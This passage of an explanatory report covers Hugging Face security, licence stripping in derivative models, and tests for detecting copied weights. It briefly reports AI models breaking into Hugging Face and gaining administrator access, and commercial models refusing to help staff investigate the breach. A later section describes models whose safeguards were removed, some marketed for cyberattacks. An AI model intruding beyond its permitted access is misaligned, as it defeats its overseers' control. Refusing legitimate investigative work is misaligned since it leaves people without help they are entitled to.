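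Hugging Face could make narrow tokens more common by carrying out its 2024 plan. Currently, only organisations with a paid subscription can refuse broad tokens. Charging for audit logs or single sign-on seems reasonable, since mostly large companies want them. Refusing broad tokens is a more basic precaution, and a small laboratory with one valuable model may need it as much as a bank does.

Expiry dates would make old leaks harmless. Many of the tokens in public datasets have probably been there for months or years, and a 30-day limit would have disabled most of them before anyone went looking. But expiry does little against a thief who acts quickly. A model the size of Miqu fills 140 gigabytes before rounding. Over a connection that carries one gigabit per second, the download takes

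140 gigabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 1,120 seconds

or about 19 minutes. Even a token that lasts only an hour leaves plenty of time to copy it. OpenAI's models needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access, so a limit of days or weeks on Hugging Face's internal credentials would not have stopped them either.

Logs cannot prevent a theft, but Hugging Face needed them to tell its customers that the intruding models had accessed only five datasets. It compared its own records with logs that the models had left on another company's service. The models could easily have deleted those logs if they had been more careful. Logs also limit the damage if someone reads them in time. The models spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day.

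Only encryption with keys that the platform does not hold would have protected private weights from an intruder with full control of Hugging Face's servers. The owner encrypts the model before uploading it, either with ordinary tools or in an encrypted format such as CryptoTensors, and gives the key only to the people and programs that need it. Someone who steals a token or breaks into the platform can then download the file but not use the weights. Encrypting models this way would also reassure owners who worry about Nvidia's planned purchase of the platform.

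The owner has to protect the key, however, and storing it in a Space's secrets would give the platform access to it again. An intruder could still delete or replace the encrypted file, so the owner needs to keep a backup and a record of the file's hash elsewhere.

Encryption also prevents Hugging Face from scanning the weights for malware or running the model for customers. That matters little to a company that only stores models there, because its own programs can decrypt the model after downloading it. A company that wants Hugging Face to run the model has to let the platform's computers decrypt it, and would need a trusted execution environment to hide the weights from whoever controls those computers.

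## Licences that disappear as models are copied

Owners who want to let people download a model but limit how they use it rely on a licence, because encryption doesn't help with this. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow almost any use, including commercial use, as long as people who pass the model on include the licence text and any copyright notice. Non-commercial licences forbid commercial use. Licences written for AI models, such as Meta's for Llama, usually list forbidden uses and require people to attach the same terms when they pass the model on.

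Two large audits suggest that these terms often get lost between the owner and the final product. The audits give good evidence that licence documentation is missing, but weaker evidence that developers break licences as often as the headline figures imply.

### How a non-commercial model becomes an MIT one

Suppose a university laboratory trains a model to transcribe conversations between doctors and patients. It publishes the weights on Hugging Face under CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets people share and adapt a work, but not commercially. The laboratory records this in the model card's metadata, a few lines at the top that software can read:

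```
license: cc-by-nc-4.0
```

The platform displays the licence on the model's page and lets visitors filter models by licence, as Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains.

A developer downloads the model, fine-tunes it on recordings made in dental surgeries and uploads the result to a new repository. The old licence was on the card, so it doesn't travel with the weights. The developer writes a new card:

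```
license: mit
base_model: university-lab/clinic-speech
```

The new page shows an MIT licence alongside a link to a model whose licence forbids commercial use. Hugging Face has both licence labels and could compare them, but its instructions for model cards describe no such check. The developer could also have left out the line linking to the original model, or published without a card, which Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* says is possible. The platform would then have no record of the connection, and the laboratory would have to prove it from the models themselves.

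A software company later searches for speech models under the MIT licence, finds this one and builds it into a product for dentists. Its lawyers check the licence label and approve the model. The company has acted in good faith, but the laboratory never gave the developer a right to commercial use, so the developer could not pass one on. If the laboratory's licence is legally binding, the company is using the weights without permission.

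Similar licence changes are common. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, compared the licence labels on 320,065 pairs of models, each an original and a model derived from it. The licences differed in 14.98% of pairs, or about 48,000. Some of these changes are harmless, such as a switch from MIT to Apache 2.0, and some developers may have had the owner's permission. But most of the changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. When a model derived from one under Google's Gemma licence had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, although the Gemma licence requires people to pass its terms on.

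Hugging Face could warn uploaders whenever a new model has a looser licence than the model it came from. This would take little effort and catch many honest mistakes, but it wouldn't catch developers who hide a model's origin.

### Clashes between models and applications

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, audited the last step in this chain, from model to application. They collected details of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models up to 22 April 2025, but traced only the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes into software. They searched GitHub for Python files containing these models' names, then checked that each program loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. They found 6,999 models in 136,375 projects, though the paper reports the same number of projects before and after the check, so the true figure may be lower. They then used a scanning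 program to identify the licences in each project's files.

The researchers counted a violation when the model's licence clashed with the application's under rules they had compiled. Of 362,424 links between a model and an application, 128,568 (35.5%) were violations. In 109,214 of these, the model had an AI-specific licence and the application a permissive one. The researchers counted this combination as a violation because AI-specific licences commonly require an application to include the model's terms.

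The paper describes these developers as relicensing the models, which is probably too strong for many of them. An application can contain only a model's name and download the weights from Hugging Face when it runs. An MIT licence on that application covers the developer's own code, but not necessarily the weights. The same researchers found that 81.5% of projects using companies' hosted models also had permissive licences, even though those developers had no weights to relicense. Most developers seem to choose a permissive licence out of habit, whichever model they use.

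The rate also depends heavily on the rules used to identify clashes. When the researchers applied the rules behind the European Commission's licensing tool to the same links, the rate was 3.2%. That is probably too low, because the Commission's rules were not written for AI licences. Leaving out every clash that involves an AI-specific licence would reduce the researchers' own rate to about 5%.

The clearest cases are the 12,586 links (3.5%) between a non-commercial model and a permissively licensed application. The application's licence allows commercial use, which the model's licence forbids. Even here, a student's project that made no money for anyone would count as a violation.

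### Missing licence texts

In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked whether models labelled with a permissive licence come with the documents that the licence requires. From 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025, they kept those with at least one like, along with the models these were derived from. They then looked for chains of a dataset, a model trained on it and a GitHub application that used the model. In 28,724 chains, all three had an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause licence.

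The researchers called an item compliant if its files contained at least 90% of the licence's text and at least one copyright notice:

| | Number examined | Licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

They argue that people who reuse a model without these documents may fall outside the licence and be exposed to a lawsuit. That risk seems remote when the owner chose the label, since an owner who marks a model "MIT" would probably struggle to sue people who relied on that label. The more practical problem is lost credit, because application developers cannot pass on a notice that the model's owner never wrote. The researchers found 907 applications that use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular language model labelled Apache 2.0, whose repository lacks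 the licence text.

Even when a model's owner had included everything required, the application preserved the model's copyright notice in only 121 of 2,104 model-to-application links (5.75%). Some of the other applications may not have needed to preserve it, because they download the model and don't distribute copies of it.

The difference between Hugging Face and GitHub is also smaller than it appears in the table. Models entered the sample because of the label on their card, whereas applications entered because the scanner had found a permissive licence in their files. An application with no licence file therefore had little chance of being included. Among all applications in complete chains, whatever their licence, 39.8% had no licence file, compared with 93.4% of models. The gap is still wide, and the platforms' customs probably explain much of it. GitHub users expect to find a licence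 file in a project, while Hugging Face asks uploaders to enter a label.

The figures of 35.5% and 3.2% measure such different things that the same model could pass one audit and fail the other:

| Case | 2025 audit | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|
| A Llama model in an MIT application | Violation | Not examined, because the model's licence isn't permissive |
| An Apache 2.0 model with no licence text in an MIT application | No violation | Model not compliant |
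| The dental model, relabelled MIT, in an MIT application | No violation | Model compliant, if the developer added the MIT text and a copyright notice |

Both audits would miss the laboratory's loss because they rely on the dental model's licence label without comparing it with the licence of the model it came from. If the company kept its product's code private, the researchers would not have seen the product.

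### Carelessness and deliberate stripping

A licence label shows what a developer declared, but not why. There is strong evidence that much of the missing licence text and copyright information is due to carelessness. In the 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues separately examined 15 of the most followed verified organisations on Hugging Face, including Google, Microsoft and Meta. Only 7 of their 462 models and datasets (1.5%) had both the licence text and a copyright notice, even though the organisations had no reason to strip notices from their own work.

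Other records on the platform are just as sloppy. Stalnaker found in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* that only 37.8% of models declared a licence in a form software could read in July 2024. Of these, 4,419 gave it as "unknown", an option Hugging Face offers without explaining when to use it. In 675 cases, a model's card listed the model as derived from itself.

About 84% of the licence changes that Laufer and colleagues recorded fit a single order, running broadly from restrictive to permissive. Deliberate stripping would produce that pattern, but so would carelessness, because permissive licences are by far the most common and a developer who picks a familiar option without thinking will usually loosen the terms. Many developers put little effort into their model cards. About 30% of derivative models had a card containing a phrase such as "automatically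 generated".

Researchers could get closer to intent by reading repositories' revision histories, which Hugging Face keeps. A developer who first displayed the original licence and later deleted it, along with the original model's name, would appear to have acted deliberately, as would one who kept an MIT label after the owner had complained. If a developer hid the model's origin from the first upload, the history would contain no such evidence.

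The owner loses the same rights whether the developer is careless or dishonest. Warnings and better defaults would help a careless developer comply, but they wouldn't stop a dishonest one, whom the owner has to find and confront.

### What a public repository lets other people do

Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) also affect what people may do with a model. ConductAtlas, which monitors the terms on its page *Hugging Face Terms of Service*, had recorded no later changes by 21 October 2026.

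Anyone who makes a repository public grants every user a "perpetual, irrevocable, worldwide, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use, reproduce, distribute and adapt its content "through our Services and functionalities". The owner can delete the repository later but cannot revoke the license.

The most natural reading of the full terms is that the laboratory's non-commercial licence prevails, although that clause alone might seem to let the software company sell the laboratory's model. Under the terms, content with a notice of a "reasonable and customary license" is meant to stay under that licence when others use or distribute it, and neither party may remove references to the licence. On this reading, the developer broke the terms by replacing the laboratory's licence with MIT. However, the laboratory may be unable to enforce the terms itself, because the developer's agreement is with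 Hugging Face.

If a model has no licence, the general permission may be the only one that users have. How far it extends is unclear, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers is arguably no longer using it "through" Hugging Face's services. A cautious company would ask the owner. An owner who leaves the licence blank may not be reserving all rights, and may even grant users more rights than a carefully chosen licence would.

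Uploaders also promise that they own what they post or have the right to post it, and Hugging Face relies on this promise. Someone who breaks it cannot give others rights that they themselves lack. The person who uploaded Miqu, for example, could not license Mistral's weights to anyone.

An owner who discovers a breach can send Hugging Face a copyright complaint. If the uploader files a valid objection, the owner has 14 US business days to take legal action, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that any user can also report a repository for a legal or ethical problem, which opens a public discussion. The company may remove content whenever it has a concern. These procedures all depend on somebody noticing the problem. Hugging Face's *Licenses* also reminds users to "seek out and respect" a project's licence.

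### Limits on what people do with a model

An owner can see a missing notice by opening the repository, and may find a commercial product through its advertising. Limits on use are harder to enforce. The Gemma licence, for instance, forbids using the model to create pornography, but people can run it on their own computers, where Google cannot see their prompts.

Such limits are still fairly rare. Of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, only 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable-use policy, which lists things users must not do with the model (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*). But these limits may be spreading. Longpre and colleagues found that models whose licences include such policies were gaining download share, mostly from models with fewer restrictions.

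Some owners undermine their own policies. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights and doesn't let owners forbid particular uses, so an owner who publishes a model under it and lists forbidden uses elsewhere gives users conflicting terms. Alibaba has done this with many of its Qwen models, whose cards don't mention its usage policy. US courts have also been sceptical of terms that people could easily miss and never had to accept. Chae and colleagues recommend writing the limits into the licence itself. A gated repository would also help, because users have to accept the terms before downloading. Neither measure would let the owner see what people do with the model afterwards.

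Models with their safeguards removed are the hardest case, because removing safeguards need not break a model's licence. Figures from 10a Labs imply that roughly three in ten of these models come from Qwen, which Alibaba publishes mostly under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits modification. Roughly two in five come from Llama or Gemma, whose owners restrict use and may have grounds to object. For the rest, the platform's own rules may matter more than the licence.

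Hugging Face's content policy prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. It also prohibits content that attempts to generate malicious code. But Stokel-Walker points out that someone can remove a model's safeguards without designing it for either purpose. The platform held more than 6,500 models with their safeguards removed in July 2026.

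In early October, Hugging Face removed one such model, a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for "offensive cyber". In November, the platform still hosted models by the same creator that were described as unrestricted, and models from other accounts that were marketed for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed that model and left the others.

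Critics accept that a determined criminal could remove the safeguards without help, but Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, objects to making the finished models available to everyone. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, called them "certainly problematic". The danger grows as open-weight models improve. In September Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without safeguards complied with every harmful request.

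Defenders reply that a model without safeguards is not necessarily a weapon. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool for removing safeguards, regards them as censorship and says the tool merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Safeguards can also obstruct legitimate work, as they did when Hugging Face staff tried to use commercial models to investigate the July break-in and were blocked. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse requests, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn".

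10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended these models, and classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious. The other 75% could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. An AI model sorted the applications and nobody checked its accuracy, so the split is approximate. It suggests that a ban on all such models would affect many people with no obvious bad intentions, but also that malicious uses are too common to dismiss as hypothetical.

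Even removing a prolific uploader has a limited effect. One account that had published 936 compressed copies of such models has disappeared from the platform, along with its models. But according to 10a Labs, other copies remain elsewhere, including on Ollama, a popular tool for downloading and running models.

Hugging Face could at least apply its October decision consistently and take down every model advertised for attacks. This would make such models harder for casual users to find and would leave up models that aren't advertised that way. But because the weights work just as well under a neutral name, uploaders would soon learn to drop the advertising.

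## Proving that one published model was copied from another

When a developer leaves the original's name off a model card, the owner has to prove the copying from the models themselves.

In 2024 a student team withdrew a model after the original model's developers found that it could read ancient characters they had taught their own model from unpublished images. In 2025 Huawei denied copying a model. The accusation rested mostly on statistical similarities between two sets of weights, and the dispute is unresolved. Researchers now have better tests, which usually recognise a fine-tuned copy. But they have tried them on a few hundred models at most, and even a small error rate could produce many false accusations on a platform with millions of models.

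### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

On 29 May 2024, three students, two of them at Stanford University, announced Llama3-V, a language model that could also interpret images. They claimed that $500 was enough to train a model better than OpenAI's GPT-4V, according to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024).

Within days, a Hugging Face user accused Llama3-V's developers of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open-weight model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. In *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*, pzc163 pointed out that the two models had the same structure and configuration file apart from renamed variables. They also shared a tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces for the model, and it included special symbols that MiniCPM's developers had invented. Llama3-V's author replied that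 the tokenizer came from an older MiniCPM model, but that model's tokenizer file was different.

This was good evidence of copied code, but a team can borrow published code and still train its own weights. OpenBMB, the group behind MiniCPM, therefore examined Llama3-V's weights and found that they ran correctly in MiniCPM's code after the variables were renamed.

OpenBMB then tested both models on a skill it had never announced. Its researchers had scanned characters written on bamboo during China's Warring States period, labelled them by hand and used them to train MiniCPM. They had not published the images. On 1,000 of these images, Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave the same answer 87% of the time. Both models were built on Meta's Llama 3. OpenBMB also tested other models built on Llama 3 and found no matching answers between any other pair, so the shared starting point could not explain the result.

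The mistakes are even more telling. Llama3-V misread 236 images and MiniCPM misread 194, and 182 of these were the same images. From those figures:

images both read correctly = 1,000 − 236 − 194 + 182 = 752

images with the same wrong answer = 870 − 752 = 118

Two models that learned to read the characters independently would often agree on correct answers, but 118 identical misreadings are much harder to explain without copying. OpenBMB also added random noise to MiniCPM's weights and got results nearly the same as Llama3-V's. This suggests that Llama3-V was a slightly altered copy, though OpenBMB raised this only as a question.

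Two of the students, Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, apologised, withdrew the model and took responsibility for failing to check its originality. South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model* quotes their admission that "our architecture is very similar". Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code* reports that they said the third student had written the code and had not answered their requests for proof that it was original.

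MiniCPM's developers had published it, so downloading it was not theft. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) treats the case as a breach of an open-source licence, because the students released a derivative model without proper credit. The students had also hidden their model's Hugging Face page, so OpenBMB posted a copy of the weights for others to check. An owner who suspects copying would be wise to save the suspected copy's files before complaining.

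### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen

Huawei published its language model Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025 and said it had trained the model from scratch. On 4 July, a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that the model came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. "MoE" stands for mixture of experts, a design in which each layer contains many small "expert" networks and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. A developer can make such a model by copying parts of an ordinary one into the experts and training the result further, a method called upcycling. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argued in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had upcycled Qwen.

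The accusers' main evidence was a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the two models' weights. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that they also found a notice in Huawei's code reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", and that the author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", as quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab said that some basic components drew on other developers' open-source code, and that it had followed the licences and marked that code. Borrowed code would explain the copyright notice but not a match between the weights.

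The accusers' analysis then disappeared from GitHub, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. It reappeared with further comparisons in sweetsky123's *LLM-Fingerprint*, which conceded that one or two similarities could be coincidence but argued that Pangu had too many. For example, both models add extra numbers called biases in a part of each layer where most open models, including the later Qwen3, have none. *LLM-Fingerprint* also mentioned messages confirming the accusation from people who claimed to work on Huawei's team, but the group could not verify their identities. The new repository became read-only on 31 July 2025.

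No court or independent body seems to have ruled on the dispute. Huawei could largely settle it by releasing copies of the model saved early in training. If Huawei trained the model from scratch, the earliest weights should look almost random, and if it started from Qwen, they should look like Qwen's. Alibaba publishes Qwen2.5-14B under Apache 2.0, so Huawei would have had permission to build on the weights. The wrongdoing would be removing Alibaba's notices and telling customers that Huawei had developed the model from scratch.

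### What a similarity score measures

A fingerprint, unlike a watermark such as Miqu's, is a trait that a model already has. Yoon and colleagues took theirs from the attention matrices, four grids of weights in each layer that control how the model relates one word to another. They calculated each grid's standard deviation, which measures how widely its weights spread around their average. For each of the four types of grid, they then checked whether the standard deviation rose and fell at the same layers in both models.

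Here is an invented example with four layers:

| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Correlation with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 22 | 26 | 24 | – |
| Suspect | 31 | 33 | 42 | 38 | 0.99 |
| Unrelated model A | 25 | 21 | 22 | 28 | −0.08 |
| Unrelated model B | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 0.80 |

To get the suspect's score, subtract each model's average from its four numbers. The original's become −3, −1, 3 and 1, and the suspect's become −5, −3, 6 and 2. Multiply them in pairs, add up the products and divide by a term that keeps the result between −1 and 1:

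correlation = (15 + 3 + 18 + 2) ÷ √(20 × 74) = 38 ÷ 38.5 = 0.99

where 20 and 74 are the sums of each model's squared differences. The suspect's numbers are much larger than the original's, but they go up and down in the same places. A copier therefore cannot hide the match by multiplying all the weights by a constant, or by shuffling the weights within each grid.

This measure can give a high score to unrelated models. Unrelated model B scores 0.80, although it shares only one trait with the original, which is that its numbers tend to increase in later layers. Real models have dozens of layers, which makes an accidental match less likely, but similar designs and training methods can still produce similar trends. Among the 12 models that Yoon and colleagues compared, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, well above the zero expected for patterns with nothing in common. Some pairs within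 the Qwen family reached 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to natural variation among models that share training methods.

Against that background, a score of 0.927 is suspicious but not conclusive. The accusation has other support, since the pattern survived in several models with a known origin, including one that Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller Qwen model, and Pangu's other weights also resembled Qwen's. But 12 models are too few to show how often unrelated models score that high. The paper also cites Pangu as proof that the fingerprint survives training on 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text), which assumes the accusation is true.

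A stronger test compares the order of the units in each network's layers, which is arbitrary. Two models that start from separate random weights are unlikely to have corresponding units in the same positions, even if they later learn from the same text. A fine-tuned copy mostly keeps the original model's order. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) turns such comparisons into a p-value, the probability that independently trained models would match at least as closely by chance.

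The researchers ran the test on 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2, so a shared architecture was not evidence that two models were related. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values, even though one of the models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number originally used to train Llama 2. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu came from Llama 2, as Mistral's chief executive had said.

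A copier could shuffle a model's units before publishing it, to hide the copying. *AWM* (2026) describes a fingerprint that counters this by first matching up the corresponding parts of the two models. It is meant to survive heavy further training, pruning (deleting some of the weights) and upcycling (converting the model into a mixture-of-experts model). Huawei and Alibaba have both published their models' weights, so outsiders can run tests like these on Pangu without either company's help.

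### Sorting models into families

The methods described so far compare a suspected copy with one particular original. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (Wu, Zhao and Wang, 2025) presents TensorGuard, a tool that picks the most likely parent from several candidates.

TensorGuard feeds random noise into a model's layers and calculates gradients, which measure how much a small change in each weight would alter a layer's output. It repeats this 30 times and summarizes the gradients in 16 numbers, such as their average and spread. It then finds the base model whose numbers are most similar.

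Wu and colleagues tested TensorGuard on eight base models and 50 derivatives from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families. It matched 47 of the derivatives (94%) to the right base model. The researchers attribute the three errors to extensive fine-tuning. TensorGuard assigned all three models to Llama, including one derived from Gemma and one from Qwen, so a platform that relied on it would have told their developers to credit Meta.

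All 50 test models descended from one of the eight candidates, so the 94% does not measure how often TensorGuard would accuse an innocent developer. Two of the 16 numbers are the counts of weights and layers, so the tool may partly be recognising a model's size and design. A fair test would include models with the same architecture as Llama but trained from scratch. The derivatives had undergone several kinds of fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues argue that the method should also work on quantised models, but they report no separate score for these or for merged models.

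### When the weights are hidden

A company can copy an open-weight model and sell access to it without releasing the weights. The original model's owner can then only compare how the two models behave, much as OpenBMB did with the bamboo characters.

Few owners have a secret skill to test, so researchers usually give both models thousands of unfinished sentences and count how often they choose the same next word. Agreement is stronger evidence of copying when a sentence has many reasonable continuations, such as "On the shelf behind the door she kept her". "The capital of France is" would be useless because every competent model completes it the same way. The owner also needs to test unrelated models for comparison. If the suspect agrees with the owner's model on 640 of 1,000 sentences but with unrelated models on only 400 to 450, the difference needs an explanation.

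If two models give similar answers, the suspect's developer may have copied the owner's weights. But the models may also have learned from many of the same web pages, or the developer may have trained a different network on the answers of the owner's model. Training on those answers is called distillation, and the owner may object to it too, but it is a different accusation from copying weights. A comparison of weights would probably miss distillation, so an owner who can compare both weights and answers should do so.

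Shared training data can also mislead tests that look inside a model. *SeedPrints* (2026) found that existing fingerprints become unreliable when researchers use them to track a model through large-scale pre-training, because they rely on traits that appear only after a lot of training. Its alternative looks for traces of the random weights a model starts from, which two companies are very unlikely to share even if they train on the same web pages.

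### False alarms among millions of models

A test's false-positive rate is the share of unrelated pairs of models that it wrongly calls related. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured this rate for an existing behaviour test on 176 language models. The test recognised 146 of 160 related pairs and wrongly called one of 2,400 unrelated pairs related, a false-positive rate of about 0.04%. Of the 147 pairs it called related, 146 were correct.

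If Hugging Face could compare a new upload with every one of its 3,273,389 public model repositories, it should expect

3,273,389 ÷ 2,400 = 1,364 false alarms

for that upload alone. The model might have one real parent among them, or none. The test has not become less accurate, but it now has far more chances to go wrong.

Comparing each upload with only the 1,000 most popular base models would reduce this to an average of 0.4 false alarms per upload. But the platform has grown by about 2,900 repositories a day since July 2024, so there would still be roughly 1,200 false alarms a day. These figures are rough because many repositories don't contain language models, and the false-alarm rate is based on a single error, so it could easily be several times too high or too low.

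A platform can also make the test stricter, so that it accuses fewer innocent developers but misses more copies. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, proposed in February 2026 to compare all the candidates together instead of testing each pair separately. Their method works like this:

1. It gives the suspect and all the candidates the same prompts, up to 100,000 of them, and measures how far each candidate's answers differ from the suspect's.
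2. It picks the candidate closest to the suspect.
3. It shuffles the results among the candidates 1,000 times, to see how often chance alone would put one of them so close.
4. If this happens in no more than 5% of the shuffles, it adds the candidate to a list of likely ancestors and goes back to step 2 with the rest. Otherwise it stops.

The researchers tested the method on a collection of 455 models with up to 3 billion weights each. When a suspect had two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list contained both of them 96% of the time. It had 2.1 names on average, so it rarely included an innocent model. Older tests did much worse as the number of candidates grew, because one false match was enough to condemn a model. With 50 candidates, a method called REEF seems to have cleared only about one innocent model in ten. (The paper reports this figure as "recall" for copied models, which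 does not fit its explanation that the errors were false alarms.)

Given enough prompts, the list is mathematically guaranteed to include every true ancestor at least 95% of the time, but it may also include models that are not ancestors. The shuffling in step 3 treats unrelated candidates as equally distant from the suspect, but an unrelated model that learned from similar text may be closer than the others. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that larger pools are more likely to contain such models.

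The method still works after repeated fine-tuning, although the signal from an ancestor weakens with each generation. In principle it also suits merged models, because it can identify several sources. Qiu and colleagues count compressed models as derivatives too, but they report their main results by number of ancestors, so it is hard to tell how much merging or compression reduces accuracy.

### Which model came first

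A similarity score is the same whichever model you start from, so it cannot show which one is the copy. Publication dates often settle this, but an accused developer can claim to have finished first and published later. The order of events came up in the Llama3-V dispute, when a user called pzc163 asked how Llama3-V's student developers could have used MiniCPM's tokenizer before MiniCPM was released.

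In September 2026, Li and colleagues published a method for answering this question using a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. If a model had only two weights, it could be drawn as a point on a plane. Suppose the parent is at (0, 0), and fine-tuning moved one child to (3, 0) and another, the witness, to (0, 4).

Seen from the parent, the two children lie in different directions, one due east and the other due north. Seen from the first child, the parent and the witness both lie roughly to the west, because the route to either one begins by undoing the child's own fine-tuning. The cosine of the angle between the two directions measures how closely they align. It is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles:

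from the parent: (3 × 0 + 0 × 4) ÷ (3 × 4) = 0

from the child: (−3 × −3 + 0 × 4) ÷ (3 × 5) = 0.6

The model with the lower score is the likely parent. The same pattern appears in real models, which have billions of weights instead of two. In the experiments, the cosine averaged 0.023 when measured from the parent and 0.553 when measured from the child.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 176 language models in 16 families. With one witness, it put parent and child in the right order 95.3% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the better of two older methods. Averaging over every available witness raised the figure to 99.4%. Most errors occurred when the child had changed much less than the witness, or when both had changed in similar ways.

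The method also worked well on merged and compressed models. When the researchers merged two models from the same family, one witness was enough to identify the original as the parent at least 95.7% of the time, although the method cannot show which two models they merged. After they rounded every model's weights to 8 bits, it was right in 97.0% of single-witness tests. It still worked when they deleted half of a child's weights, but became less reliable when they pruned all the descendants severely.

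The method assumes that the models belong to one family, so in a dispute someone would have to establish that first. The researchers relied on Hugging Face's model cards to identify each model's true parent, and these cards are often incomplete or wrong. The researchers also did not test the method on models deliberately altered to deceive it.

### An alleged leak with no original to compare

Some uploaders claim a famous origin that their model may not have. In November 2026, a repository purporting to contain an unfinished, unreleased Anthropic model appeared on Hugging Face. The uploader, burner22, wrote in *numbat* that the model had about 14 trillion weights and came from the middle of a training run. Its authenticity is in doubt, and nothing in the repository shows that the weights came from Anthropic.

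The uploader's evidence is weak. "Numbat" was supposedly Anthropic's codename for an unreleased model, but burner22 says the name had been public since a leak of other Anthropic code in March, so anyone could have used it. The uploader also points out that the files are consistent with one another and in the correct format, but a program that fills files with random numbers could produce files like that too.

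Hugging Face's own count is 6.8 trillion weights, about half the number that burner22 gives. This is not necessarily a sign of fraud. The files supposedly use a compressed format that packs two weights into each byte, and the platform may have counted bytes. With the extra numbers the format needs, each weight takes about 4.5 bits:

14 trillion weights × 4.5 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 7.9 trillion bytes

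That is close to the 7.72 terabytes the uploader lists. The numbers therefore fit together, but a careful forger would make sure of that.

A fingerprint test needs the original model for comparison, and outsiders do not have Anthropic's weights. They could still check whether the files contain the kind of structure that training produces, or whether someone had repackaged a public model. Running the model would be difficult, since burner22 says that it takes about 85 specialised chips just to hold it. Anthropic could compare the files with its own, but it might not want to confirm a real leak, and if it denied one, the public could not check the denial.

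The repository includes its own program for loading the model. Users who try the model also take a risk, because one of the methods burner22 suggests requires them to let code from the repository run on their computers. The safetensors format does not prevent this. The page showed 5,846 downloads in a month.

### Checks at upload

Hugging Face mentions no check for weights that came from another model when it describes its upload scans. Qiu and colleagues suggest that platforms use their method to screen models before accepting them.

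A large company could afford the computing. TensorGuard takes at least an hour per model on a powerful graphics processor (GPU), so checking 2,900 new repositories a day would require about 120 GPUs running constantly. At $2 an hour each, they would cost roughly $2.1 million a year, plus $6.5 million to process the models already on the platform. The cost would be higher for the largest models and lower for many small ones.

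A platform could use much less computing power by starting with a simple test. While scanning each upload for malware, Hugging Face could also calculate the spread of the weights in each layer and store a few hundred numbers per model. Comparing two such lists takes almost no time, so the platform could run the more demanding tests only on close matches.

Staff would probably cost the platform more than computing. At ten minutes each, 1,200 false alarms a day would take 200 hours to review, which is a full working day for 25 people. Most of the correct matches would not need any action either, because developers are usually allowed to build on open-weight models and often say when they have. The platform could limit the work by reviewing only uploads whose model card names no parent or the wrong one. It could first ask the uploader to correct the card, which would do little harm if the test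 was mistaken.

The owner of a private model could also give the platform a list of layer statistics without handing over the weights, and the platform could alert the owner if a similar model appeared. This might have detected Miqu on the day it leaked, even though the leaked weights were quantised.

A determined copier could run the same tests privately and keep altering the model until it passed. The further training costs money and may make the model worse, so some copiers would not bother. Others could publish the model on a platform that does not check for copies.

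## CryptoTensors, an encrypted model file format

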